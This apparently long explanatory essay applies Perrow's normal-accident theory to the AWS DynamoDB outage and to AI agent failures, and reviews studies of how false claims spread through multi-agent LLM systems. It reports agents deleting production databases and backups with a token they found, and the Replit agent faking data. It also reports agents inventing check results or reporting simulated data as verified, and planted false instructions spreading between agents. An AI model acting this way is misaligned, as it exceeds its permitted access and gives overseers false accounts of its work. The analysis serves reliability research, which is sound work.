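Late on 19 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a major outage that did not involve language models. Its database service DynamoDB became unreachable in Northern Virginia because of a fault in the software that maintains DNS records, the directory entries that translate a service's name into network addresses.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how the software works. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan for these records. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, run independently in separate locations, and any of them can put a plan into effect. AWS runs three so that the system can survive the loss of one. On that night, they interacted as follows:

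1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans, and another Enactor applied the latest.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. It relied on its original check, which was now out of date.
4. The other Enactor finished its work and started a routine clean-up of very old plans. It deleted the plan that had just come back into use, and every address for the service disappeared with it.

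The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair it by hand. The out-of-date check resembles the out-of-date notice in the price chain.

Engineers took 50 minutes to trace the problem to DNS and restored the records at 2:25 a.m. By then, the fault had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software holds a temporary lease on each physical machine and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases had expired during the outage, and when DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers slowed the incoming work and restarted some of the management machines. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

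New servers could now start, but their network settings arrived late, so working equipment failed automatic health checks and the system took it out of service. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. The whole event lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

AWS calls the flaw "latent" and the interaction between the Enactors "unlikely", which suggests that nobody had anticipated it. The engineers also needed time to understand what was happening, first with DNS and then with the leases. Whether there were several failures is less clear. Apart from the unusual delay, each program did roughly what it was written to do. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that working components can cause accidents by interacting unsafely, and that Perrow concentrated on failures. But Perrow counted faulty design and procedures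 as failures too. On that reading, the one-time check and the clean-up that could delete an active plan were both failures, and the outage comes much closer to a normal accident than either of the agent cases.

heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) instead describes a single point of failure. That explains why the loss of one record did so much damage, but not how three programs meant to protect the record managed to erase it.

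A second check just before the old plan took effect, or a rule against deleting the plan in use, would probably have prevented the outage. Either is a small code change, but someone first had to notice the gap. AWS turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the problem. Fixing DNS alone would have left the lease problem, which could recur in the next long DynamoDB outage, so AWS is also building tests of how the lease system recovers.

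### Are these just design errors?

Many commentators saw PocketOS as a simple case of giving an agent too much access. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, traced the failure to letting Cursor operate with production-level access, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blamed the decision to grant that access. In Crane's account, nobody made that decision, because the agent was working in a test environment and came across the token. But he accepted some blame, and PC Gamer quotes him as saying, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." One user replied to sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, that anyone who keeps such keys out of random files should be fine.

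These critics think the case is covered by an old rule of computer security, that each program should have only the access its task requires. The same rule would have kept Replit's agent away from the live database. Dulac and colleagues argue more generally that engineers do not have to predict every accident, because they can rule out whole classes of accident by analysing hazards. A ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has listed all the ways it might sink. Similarly, Railway's 48-hour delay protects customers from a thief or a tired employee as well as from an agent.

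The reply is that design errors like these usually do no harm until they combine. Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems have many layers of defence, so "single point failures are not enough" for a catastrophe. The token on Crane's computer did no damage until an agent searched for one. Railway's interface had long carried out commands from scripts without asking for confirmation, which suited customers whose scripts worked as intended. Crane compared himself to a driver who crashes and discovers that his car has no airbags, and argued that causing the crash does not excuse the company that claimed to have sold them.

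Both arguments would misclassify known accidents. If several failures were enough to make an accident normal, Bhopal would count, but Perrow explicitly excluded it. Three Mile Island would be ordinary if one sufficient fix made an accident ordinary, because the staff could have handled any three of its four failures more easily than all four. A better test is whether anyone could have identified the fix beforehand. Railway had already put a delay on its dashboard, and Lemkin had learned long ago to keep away from production databases. Nothing in Amazon's account suggests that anyone knew an Enactor's check could go out of date.

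Hindsight can distort this judgement. Perrow describes a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia that government inspectors declared very safe shortly before an accident. Afterwards, they returned and called the plant an accident waiting to happen. The dashboard delay and Lemkin's rule are more convincing evidence than such verdicts because both existed before the deletions.

Still, agents make the ordinary remedy harder to apply, because an agent may use any token it can find, while a script uses the one its author gave it. PocketOS would have had to consider every credential the agent could reach, including those for unrelated work.

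### The limits of incident reports

Three cases can't show what share of agent failures are normal accidents. The two agent cases each involved a single agent and its tools, so neither shows how faults spread when agents pass work to one another.

The cases that become public are also unusual. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when a failure has "broad and significant customer impact", so it need not report a faulty check that someone catches in time. The PocketOS and Replit failures became known because an angry customer posted about each one. A deleted database is easy to explain, but if five agents gradually corrupted a price table, the company might never find out why, or might blame the last agent in the chain. Published reports may therefore include too few normal accidents, which are hard to recognise.

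Perrow had similar trouble with the chemical industry. Many of the accidents in his book are from European firms because they discussed their problems more openly. American companies and trade associations generally told him that they did not want to make their problems public.

Those who do report often have something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers before he published his post, and Railway's response also promotes the company's own tools for agents. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. According to NDTV, Masad promised an investigation into exactly what had happened at Replit, so he made his first statement before that investigation.

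Incident databases can add errors of their own. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes permanent data loss, although Lemkin got the data back. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes Crane's wait for an answer as a 30-hour outage, leaves out the recovery and lists real estate among the industries affected. An accident count based on these entries would overstate the damage.

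The most serious gap in the evidence is that nobody knows how many runs went well. Dulac and colleagues argue that safety comparisons need accident rates for a particular activity over a common period of operation. Nobody can calculate such a rate from the reports on PocketOS and Replit, since they don't show how many other agents had a powerful token within reach that week and didn't use it. Perrow similarly argues that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident tend to blame them, but nobody examines the plants that had both conditions and no accident. The accident may also have required a condition C that nobody noticed.

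Aviation has dealt with part of this problem. The US Air Safety Reporting System, set up in 1975, was receiving over 4,000 reports of incidents and near accidents a year when Perrow described it. An earlier scheme run by the aviation regulator failed because pilots and controllers did not support it. The new one succeeded under NASA's supervision, with a contractor that collected the reports and a rule that guaranteed immunity to those who reported, except in extreme cases. But it recorded only what people chose to report. A harness can log every run, including uneventful ones, so companies that use agents could count both accidents and successes if they kept the logs and shared them.

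## How does one fault spread from agent to agent?

Most evidence on how faults spread between agents comes from experiments, where researchers can plant a fault and log every message. In some experiments, one false statement reached every agent within a few rounds. In others, later agents corrected more errors than they passed on unchanged. The results probably differ because only some agents had a way to check what they received.

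### How a guess becomes a fact

Suppose the wholesaler receives a blurred scan, and the reading agent can't tell whether a box of glasses costs $36 or $86. It passes on $36 with a note that the figure is a guess. The price table has no column for notes, so the updating agent enters only the number and writes "price changed to $36" in its log. When a customer asks about the price, the answering agent finds $36 in the table, the log and the web shop, and replies that the price is confirmed, even though all three records come from the same guess.

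In this case, an agent used a doubtful claim as a premise and restated it without its origin, and a later agent took the repetition for support. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested how often language models mistake repetition for support. It used 100 scenarios about invented subjects, so that no model could already know the answer. In each, a model reads five web pages that make the same claim and all depend on one weak source. On every page in one example, the founding year of a place called Veramoor is 1204, and the original source is an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing.

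Seven of the twelve models presented the claim as established in 29 to 96 percent of the scenarios. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) did so in at most 5 percent. These five weren't rejecting every claim, since they accepted 79 to 100 percent of the claims in matching scenarios with independent sources. The six models most prone to the mistake cited agreement between sources in 79 percent of the answers where they called a claim established. People make this mistake too. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites human studies of correlation neglect, the habit of treating reports that share a source as if they were independent.

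The weak source's wording mattered a great deal. In another test by Jiao and colleagues, all the pages had the same neutral tone and only the citations between them differed. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 of 100 cases when the pages shared an origin and in 93 when they had two independent origins. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had made no mistakes in the main test, the figures were 53 and 62. Sonnet's earlier accuracy had apparently depended more on the source's admission of guesswork than on the number of sources, and a summary in a pipeline can easily leave out that admission.

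In another part of the study, GPT-4o recognised 97 of the 100 weak origins when asked directly. When it then had to answer from its own written summary, without the pages, it called the claim established in 76 of the 100 answers. Adding its verdict on the source as a separate field cut this to 3. But the field can also pass on a wrong verdict. When a deliberately weak model labelled 41 of the poor sources as independent, the models that received its labels accepted nearly all of those claims.

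In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) studied longer chains by passing statements that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts through five agents running small open-weight models. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next but received no evidence to verify it with. When all five agents ran the same model, 75 percent of the outputs kept the original meaning after the first agent and 63 percent after the fifth. The share of unsupported additions rose from 21 to 31 percent.

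In chains of five different models, the share of claims that kept their meaning fell from 94 to 31 percent. Much of this drop came at the fourth position, which the same model always held, so that model may have contributed more to the drop than the length of the chain did. In single-model chains, more than 96 percent of claims kept their meaning at every stage when each claim was passed along with a record of its source, evidence and support. The format may explain part of this improvement, because a model has less opportunity to reword a claim when it copies it into a field than when it writes a summary.

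Removing the source of a false claim may not stop the claim from spreading. In the experiments of *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents sometimes went on relaying false evidence after the agent that introduced it had left. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) adds that, as agents summarise and recirculate reports, the agreement between the reports can become more visible than their common source. In Perrow's terms, that source is a common-mode connection hidden by the summaries.

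### A model of the spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe the spread with equations much like those for epidemics. They follow a single false claim through a network of agents in rounds. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or if its conclusion would not hold without the claim. Coverage is the share of all agents that have adopted the claim.

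The model has two rates. β is the chance that one agent's message leads a reader to adopt the claim in a given round. δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim again in a given round, whether because it forgets it, corrects itself or learns better from an outside check. If s is the probability that an agent holds the claim now, its probability in the next round is

(1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × p

where p is the chance that at least one of the agents it reads persuades it.

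An agent that reads several others has several chances to adopt a false claim. If β is 0.37 and four agents all repeat the claim, the chance of resisting all four is 0.63⁴, or about 16 percent, so the agent has about an 84 percent chance of adopting it. This calculation treats each repetition as a separate attempt at persuasion, which fits the models in *LaunderBench* that counted repetitions as additional evidence. For an agent that recognised that the four messages came from one source, the figure should be closer to 37 percent.

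The spectral radius, ρ, measures how the network's layout affects the spread. If every agent holding the claim sends a copy along each of its outgoing links in every round, and every copy gets through, the number of copies multiplies by ρ per round in the long run. In a full mesh of five agents, each copy produces four in the next round, so ρ is 4. In a five-agent star with two-way links, the central agent sends out four copies and each outer agent sends one back. This multiplies the copies by four every two rounds, so ρ is 2.

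While few agents hold the claim, their expected number multiplies each round by roughly 1 − δ + βρ. The claim therefore gains ground early on if βρ is greater than δ. Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ for several networks of five agents:

| Network | ρ | β | δ | βρ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
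| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

Suppose one agent in the full mesh starts with the false claim. After one round, it still holds the claim with a probability of 0.975, and each of the other four has adopted it with a probability of 0.37, so about 2.5 agents hold the claim on average. Running the equation forward gives 3.9 agents after two rounds and 4.6 after three.

Better self-correction alone could not make the claim die out in this mesh. Even if every agent dropped the claim after one round (δ = 1), each holder would already have passed it to an average of 1.48 others. The designer would have to remove links or make the agents harder to persuade. In a one-way ring, where each agent reads only one other, ρ is 1, so with the same β of 0.37 the claim would die out at any δ above 0.37. The ring is only an illustration, because Xie and colleagues did not test one and β varied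 widely between the networks they did test.

These estimates come from an unusually simple test in which the researchers planted a random codeword, ran five rounds, and counted an agent as a carrier if its output contained the exact codeword. They repeated this twenty times for each network. A meaningless codeword can't be false, so the agents had no reason to correct it, and a δ close to zero is unsurprising. The researchers also fitted the model to logs of planted false instructions. For two mesh systems, β was 0.27 and 0.36, close to the codeword result. However, the model's predictions of coverage across all the systems were typically off by about 17 percentage points, compared with 4 for the codeword in the mesh.

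### Why the rule fails for a chain

The codeword reached 92 percent of the agents in the one-way chain, although the rule predicts no growth there. Messages in a one-way chain never come back, so the copies run out at the last agent and ρ is 0. This means βρ can't exceed δ, however large β is.

The rule tests whether a claim would keep multiplying, but a fault only has to survive each step to reach the end of a chain. If each of four links has one chance to pass the fault on and does so 92 percent of the time, the fault gets through all four in 72 percent of runs. The steps that are hardest to undo come last in the wholesaler's chain, so a fault can do its worst damage there without multiplying.

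Xie and colleagues fitted their full equation to the chain, and it matched the results well. They report the difference between βρ and δ only for a star and a mesh, and they call the rule a "theoretical heuristic", not a guarantee for working systems. A designer who used only this rule to compare a chain with a mesh would wrongly conclude that the chain was safe.

Links that carry corrections can also help a fault spread. The wholesaler's checking agent can send a faulty table back to the updating agent. The company added this return link to catch errors, but it creates a loop between the two agents and raises ρ from 0 to 1. By the rule, a false claim can now grow if β exceeds δ. Because the spectral radius depends only on which agents read which others, the corrections can help only by lowering β or raising δ.

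*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tracks the spread of errors without using the threshold. It compares matched runs with and without a planted error to measure how much each agent's output changes when its input changes. An agent may reject, revise or adopt the error. The paper then combines these responses along every path from the error to the final answer, treating each round of a loop as a separate step. Because every run is finite, the calculation works for loops as well as chains.

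The method was tested on six kinds of workflow with three models. Its predicted ranking of the conditions by sensitivity to errors had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A direct statistical prediction that ignored the paths reached 0.47. This is good evidence that the route of an error matters. But the method predicts how much the final text will change, and a large change does not always make the task fail.

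A designer may learn most of what they need to know from the last exchange between agents. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) predicted which agents would make errors and found that, in sequential systems, tracking risk over several steps improved the score by only 0.03 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

### One outdated notice in six frameworks

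Xie and colleagues also planted a meaningful claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They tested six frameworks (software kits for building multi-agent systems), with three or four agents in each. They put the claim in one agent's instructions and counted how many agents used it in their work.

In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, which was set up as a chain, coverage averaged 89.2 percent and varied considerably between runs. In the chains the notice advanced one agent at a time, while in the stars it spread abruptly once the central agent had adopted it. Several teams included a reviewer or quality-control agent, but these agents did not reliably stop the spread.

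The result shows how agents handle a fault from a source they trust. An agent has little reason to doubt its own instructions, and the other agents probably had no independent knowledge of where the data was. When the researchers instead inserted a bare false claim as a single message, in most settings it almost never reached the final product, although it often did when worded more persuasively. The near-total spread of the notice is therefore a poor estimate of how far an ordinary mistake spreads.

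How far a fault appears to spread also depends on how researchers count it. When an agent reports another agent's error, an automatic judge can mistake the report for the error itself. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) found this problem in a travel-planning experiment where the booking agent had instructions for the wrong destination. Xie and colleagues avoided it by not counting mentions in which an agent rejected the planted notice.

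They also argue that errors become harder to reverse as agents build on them. When they intervened at step 2, an average of one round of work already contained the error, compared with 3.9 rounds at step 6. This increase is true almost by definition, because a later correction leaves more time for the error to spread. It means more work needs redoing, but it doesn't show that late corrections are more likely to fail.

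### Where faults entered 95 failed runs

In an ordinary failed run, unlike one with a planted fault, someone has to find where the fault started. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* for 95 failed runs from two public collections, covering six multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks required the agents to answer questions by searching the web or writing code.

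A separate instance of Claude, a language model, annotated each run. It read the whole record and looked for the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure. It then noted each point where the agents reused the resulting error, any evidence against that error, and what the agents did with the evidence. It had to cite a specific place in the record for every step it named, so that a reader could check it.

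Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a run from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The fault was the decision to rename the account, and the error was the belief that Alex had received the question. The agent held that belief to the end, although two screens had shown evidence against it.

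Faults usually began early. In the 88 runs from the larger collection, the median fault began 18 percent of the way through, or at about step 6 of a 33-step run. The most common kind, in 42 percent of all 95 runs, was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26 percent, an agent made something up, such as a fact or the result of a check it never ran. In 11 percent, an agent misread or ignored an observation.

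Agents reused the error at a median of five points, or hops, per run between the fault and the visible failure, with a range of two to eight. The number of agents affected can be smaller than the number of hops, because one agent can reuse its own error several times. The error typically passed from a false belief to a message to another agent, and then to an action. Misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with 5 for invented information.

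In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

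An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the error. Often the agents changed their next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form. Xie and colleagues saw something similar when they tested a program that screened the claims in each message and blocked the false ones. When the program screened claims without blocking them, only 3.1 percent of runs ended free of the planted claim, barely more than the 2.2 percent with no protection.

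Claude's annotations may be unreliable. Wang and colleagues report no check of agreement with human annotators, and Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 records. For the 88 runs in the larger collection, people had marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude placed the start of the fault within one step of theirs in 59 percent of these runs. Its answer was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. An earlier answer can be right, since a bad plan may precede the step that acts on it. But Claude also had hindsight, because it had read each run to the end.

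Like the incident reports, the sample contains only failures, so the seven runs out of 68 don't show how often agents use contrary evidence in general.

### When later agents correct the error

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) scored complete chains, whether or not they ended well. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten subjects including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers. The researchers split the answers into separate claims, compared the claims with reference facts and gave each answer an error score from 0 to 1.

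In the three-agent chains, the average error score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. The researchers also followed individual claims from each agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error stayed | 21.3% |
| The error became weaker | 19.4% |
| The claim disappeared | 11.4% |
| The error became worse | 7.3% |
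| The next agent spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| The claim changed in some other way | 1.6% |

So corrections were almost five times as common as errors that got worse. But the chains also lost some correct information, and a separate measure of factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Leaving out doubtful claims can improve an answer's error score, even if some of those claims are true.

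The fall in errors could mean only that LLaMA-3-70B made fewer of them, because the averages show that GPT-5.3 always came first in the main runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third. A further test with the models in different orders suggests that this is part of the explanation. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271 (lower is better), while chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. But GPT-5.3 had averaged 0.418 when it went first, so it did better with earlier answers to work from. Later models therefore seem to correct some errors, at least in short chains.

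These agents had an advantage over those that received the outdated notice, because a model can check an earlier answer about photosynthesis against what it learned in training but has no such knowledge of where a company keeps its data. Even within the study, the average error score varied by topic, at 0.265 for photosynthesis and 0.487 for black holes.

General knowledge also helps agents catch some errors more than others. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a wrong answer from outside more often when it matches one they already found plausible. It warns that tests with arbitrary wrong answers can miss this danger. At the wholesaler, an agent might question a box of glasses for $3, because glasses rarely cost so little. If the reading agent enters $38 instead of $36, the price looks plausible, and a later agent can find the mistake only by checking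 the supplier's notice.

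## Does loosening the links between agents shorten a fault's path?

According to Perrow's theory, a fault should travel less far when the coupling is looser. Experiments with agents partly support this. Second routes and links that filter messages have stopped many faults, but teams whose agents had no links to each other often did worse than teams that communicated. Links can help agents catch faults as well as spread them. For example, an agent can catch a plausible wrong price only if it can see the supplier's notice, but the link to that notice can also deliver an out-of-date copy.

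### Three ways to loosen a link

"Looser" can refer to three different changes.

| Change | Example at the wholesaler | How it might contain a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer links | The email agent no longer reads the updating agent's log | A wrong statement in the log can't reach the emails |
| Slower links | The shop waits a day before it shows a new price | Someone has time to notice the $3 box |
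| Filtering links | A program holds any price change of more than 30 percent | The $3 price stops at the program |

Perrow lists waiting time and buffers as features of loose coupling, but not a small number of links. Cutting links can make coupling tighter, since he counts a system with only one route to its goal as tightly coupled. A chain connects its agents with the fewest possible links, and each agent depends entirely on the one before it. By contrast, in the model of spread by Xie and colleagues, removing links can only lower ρ or leave it unchanged.

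Designers can't cut links freely, because agents need some of them to do the work. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) examines which conditions let a network of a given size both work reliably when nothing is wrong and keep errors from multiplying.

Most of the experiments below vary which agents receive each other's output, and some add filters. None deliberately slows a link to give someone time to react, so they can't show whether waiting helps.

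### One faulty agent in six systems

In an early study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared six existing multi-agent systems with three kinds of structure. In the linear systems, messages went one way down a chain. In the flat systems, all the agents talked back and forth. The hierarchical systems combined both, for example with two debaters and a judge.

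The researchers made one agent in each system faulty. They either rewrote its instructions so it would make subtle mistakes, or altered its messages before the other agents received them. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and worked on programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and comparing texts.

On a 100-point scale, the average score fell by 5.5 points in the hierarchical systems, 10.5 in the flat ones and 23.7 in the linear ones. The order was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. The systems with the least communication between agents therefore lost the most points, which is evidence against the idea that fewer links keep faults from spreading.

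But the six systems differed in their number of agents, from two to five, and in the agents' roles and instructions, as well as in their links. In the hierarchical systems, several agents attempted the same task, so the agent at the top could compare their answers. That comparison may have helped more than the pattern of links did.

How noticeable a mistake was also mattered. In some systems, putting more errors into one message did less harm because the other agents noticed them and asked for a correction. In one programming task, an agent told to fix a planted error also fixed an older one nearby. Planted errors raised one debate system's score on comparing texts by up to 12.1 percent. But a code comment saying that "the bug had been corrected" could lead all six systems to accept code that was still wrong.

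Huang and colleagues then tried two filters: an instruction for every agent to challenge the work it received, and an additional agent that read all the messages and corrected them. In a three-agent programming chain, a faulty coder had cut the share of problems solved from 76.2 to 43.3 percent. Using both filters raised it to 75.0 percent, recovering 96.4 percent of the loss.

The chain kept all its links, so this is direct evidence that filtering can contain a fault without removing any of them. But filtering was easy here because the problems were short and self-contained, and an agent that can solve a problem itself is well placed to spot a wrong solution. It would not have that advantage when checking a supplier's new price, which it cannot work out for itself.

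### The same task with different links

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, removed many of these differences by giving every arrangement of agents the same tools, the same task instructions and a matched budget of text to generate. The current version of the study covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one arrangement and one benchmark. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks covered financial analysis, web research, office tasks, Minecraft crafting, software repair and command-line work.

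The researchers compared five arrangements:

- a single agent
- three independent agents that never communicate, followed by a step that merges their answers
- a star, in which an orchestrator directs three agents
- a full mesh, in which three agents debate over three rounds
- a hybrid, which is a star with some direct links between the outer agents

The table shows how three of the team arrangements changed the success rate on four of the benchmarks, relative to a single agent.

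| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Independent agents | Star | Full mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.7% |
| Minecraft crafting | 56.8% | −70% | −50.4% | −41.4% |

These are relative changes, so the star's 80.8 percent gain in financial analysis means its success rate was 63.1 percent instead of 34.9 percent. The independent agents came last among the teams on all four benchmarks.

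The large differences between benchmarks come mainly from the tasks. Three agents can divide up a financial question, with one looking at revenue, another at costs and a third at competitors. In Minecraft, each crafting step uses up materials and changes what the next step can use. The steps have a fixed order and little room for error, which makes the task tightly coupled. Dividing it among agents does not loosen that coupling, and the agents have to keep telling each other what is left in the inventory, which takes up text they could have used for planning.

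The wholesaler has both kinds of work. It could give notices from twenty suppliers to twenty agents with no links between them, because one supplier's prices don't depend on another's. But reading a notice, updating the table and checking the result depend on each other no matter how many agents share the work.

### What the figure of 17.2 measures

The study is best known for its estimates of error amplification, measured against a score of 1 for a single agent: 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for the mesh, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the star. These figures cannot be ratios of failure probabilities, although an earlier version of the paper defined them that way. The single agent failed at 53.4 percent of the tasks, so even a team that failed every time would have a ratio of only 1.9.

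The current version calls the figures trace-level, meaning they come from analyzing the text of the agents' execution records. A record can contain many mistakes even if the run ends with the right answer, so the paper's average success rates better indicate how often tasks failed.

| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Tasks failed | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
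| Independent agents | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Full mesh | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Star | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

Independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, while the other teams failed about as often as a single agent. The study also found that, on average, the three arrangements with communication reduced factual errors by 22.7 percent, while the independent agents increased them by 4.6 percent.

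The independent agents did worst on all these measures, even though they never exchanged a message and so could not have misled each other. They did worst because the merging step combined their three answers without checking them, so a mistake by any agent could go straight into the final answer. Each agent was therefore tightly coupled to the result, despite being loosely coupled to the other agents. In the star, the orchestrator reviewed the agents' work before using it, and in the mesh, the agents challenged each other.

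The trace-level figures call for some caution because Kim and colleagues used a single value per arrangement for all benchmarks. In their statistical model of the first four benchmarks, amplified errors appeared to do more harm in tasks with many tools, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when they added the other two.

Independent agents sometimes do slightly better than a single agent. In a further test on web research, three independent agents running Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded in 40 percent of the tasks, compared with 36 percent for a single agent. With Gemini 3.0 Flash, they succeeded in 36 percent, compared with 34. With GPT-5.2, they did worse, at 35 percent compared with 45.

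The study's most robust finding is that extra agents helped less, and often did harm, once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. This has little to do with how the agents are linked. As models improve, more tasks will pass the 45 percent mark, so there will be less reason to split up the work.

### A fault in one input or in all of them

Yu and colleagues, whose error-tracing method appears in the previous section, also used their matched runs to measure how much a planted error, such as a changed name, date or quantity, lowered accuracy. In some tests the error was in the input that all the agents shared, and in others only one agent received it.

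The six workflows were a chain, a parallel vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a loop with feedback and a mesh. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the factual error was in the shared input, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

The agents had the same links whether one of them or all of them started with the error. A single agent with a bad input could pass the error on, but this usually did little damage, probably because the others still had the correct information. Most of the damage came from giving all the agents the same error at the start. That is a common-mode connection, and removing links between the agents would not protect them from it. Removing links might even make things worse in the tests where one agent had the error, because the others could not correct it.

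At the wholesaler, a supplier's typing error is a fault in the shared input, since the reading agent and the checking agent read the same notice. An out-of-date copy held only by the checking agent is a fault in that agent's input alone. As the price chain showed, the second fault can be just as harmful if the checking agent can reject the right price. The small average losses in the experiment don't rule out such cases.

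A shared error harmed some workflows much more than others. With Qwen2.5-14B, one of the three models, it cut accuracy from 38 to 8 percent in the mesh but only from 34 to 28 percent in the feedback loop. In both workflows, agents receive messages back from agents they have influenced, so the presence of loops can't explain the difference. The workflows also used different roles and instructions, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these from the effects of the links.

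The largest of the three models, with 122 billion parameters, had the highest accuracy in every workflow when the input was clean. It still lost 21 to 33 points in the multi-agent workflows when the shared input was wrong.

The path-based method's ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, and this hardly varied between the three models. The method predicted the size of the effect much less well. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct prediction, which ignored the paths. On ErrPropBench-10, a set of 1,500 questions that the researchers assembled from ten subjects and question collections, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. A designer could use the method to decide which of two workflows is more sensitive, but not to estimate how much damage a fault will do.

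The method can also help a designer decide where to add a link. The researchers used it to choose one agent in each workflow and gave that agent passages from a document search. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 points compared with no search and used 16 percent more text. Giving the same passages to every agent used much more text and was less accurate for one of the three models. All three models belong to the Qwen family, so other models may respond differently.

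### One extra route

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding a link. Their basic workflow was a chain in which a planner instructed a worker, the worker sent its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reported to an agent that made the final decision. A second workflow kept this chain but also sent the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent. In a third, a supervisor gave the worker its task, checked the evidence and made the decision.

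The researchers then interfered with the messages so that some never arrived, some missed a deadline, and others were incomplete, altered or out of date. The study covered more than 29,000 runs across 100 tasks, including online shopping, software repair and office work.

With a fault in the messages, the workflow with the extra route succeeded in 53.0 percent of runs, compared with 3.3 percent for the chain and 3.2 percent for the supervisor. In a matched comparison, switching to this workflow rescued 19.3 to 27.0 percent of the failed runs, while switching the model rescued at most 4.5 percent. The workflow had more links than the chain, but it was more loosely coupled in Perrow's terms because the evidence had another way to reach its destination.

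The 50-point gap depends heavily on which messages the researchers chose to disrupt. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the handover of evidence, which the extra route duplicated, and the duplicate was always intact. When the worker's instructions or a tool's reply went missing instead, the workflows differed by less than one point. Some tasks also required the right evidence, so a run could give the correct answer and still count as a failure.

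The extra route also had a drawback here, because it bypassed the verifier. A second route helps if a message is lost or damaged, but if the worker makes a mistake, both routes carry it and one carries it unchecked. If the wholesaler sent each extracted price directly to the publishing agent as well as to the price table, the second copy would help if the table became corrupted, but not if the reading agent had dropped a digit.

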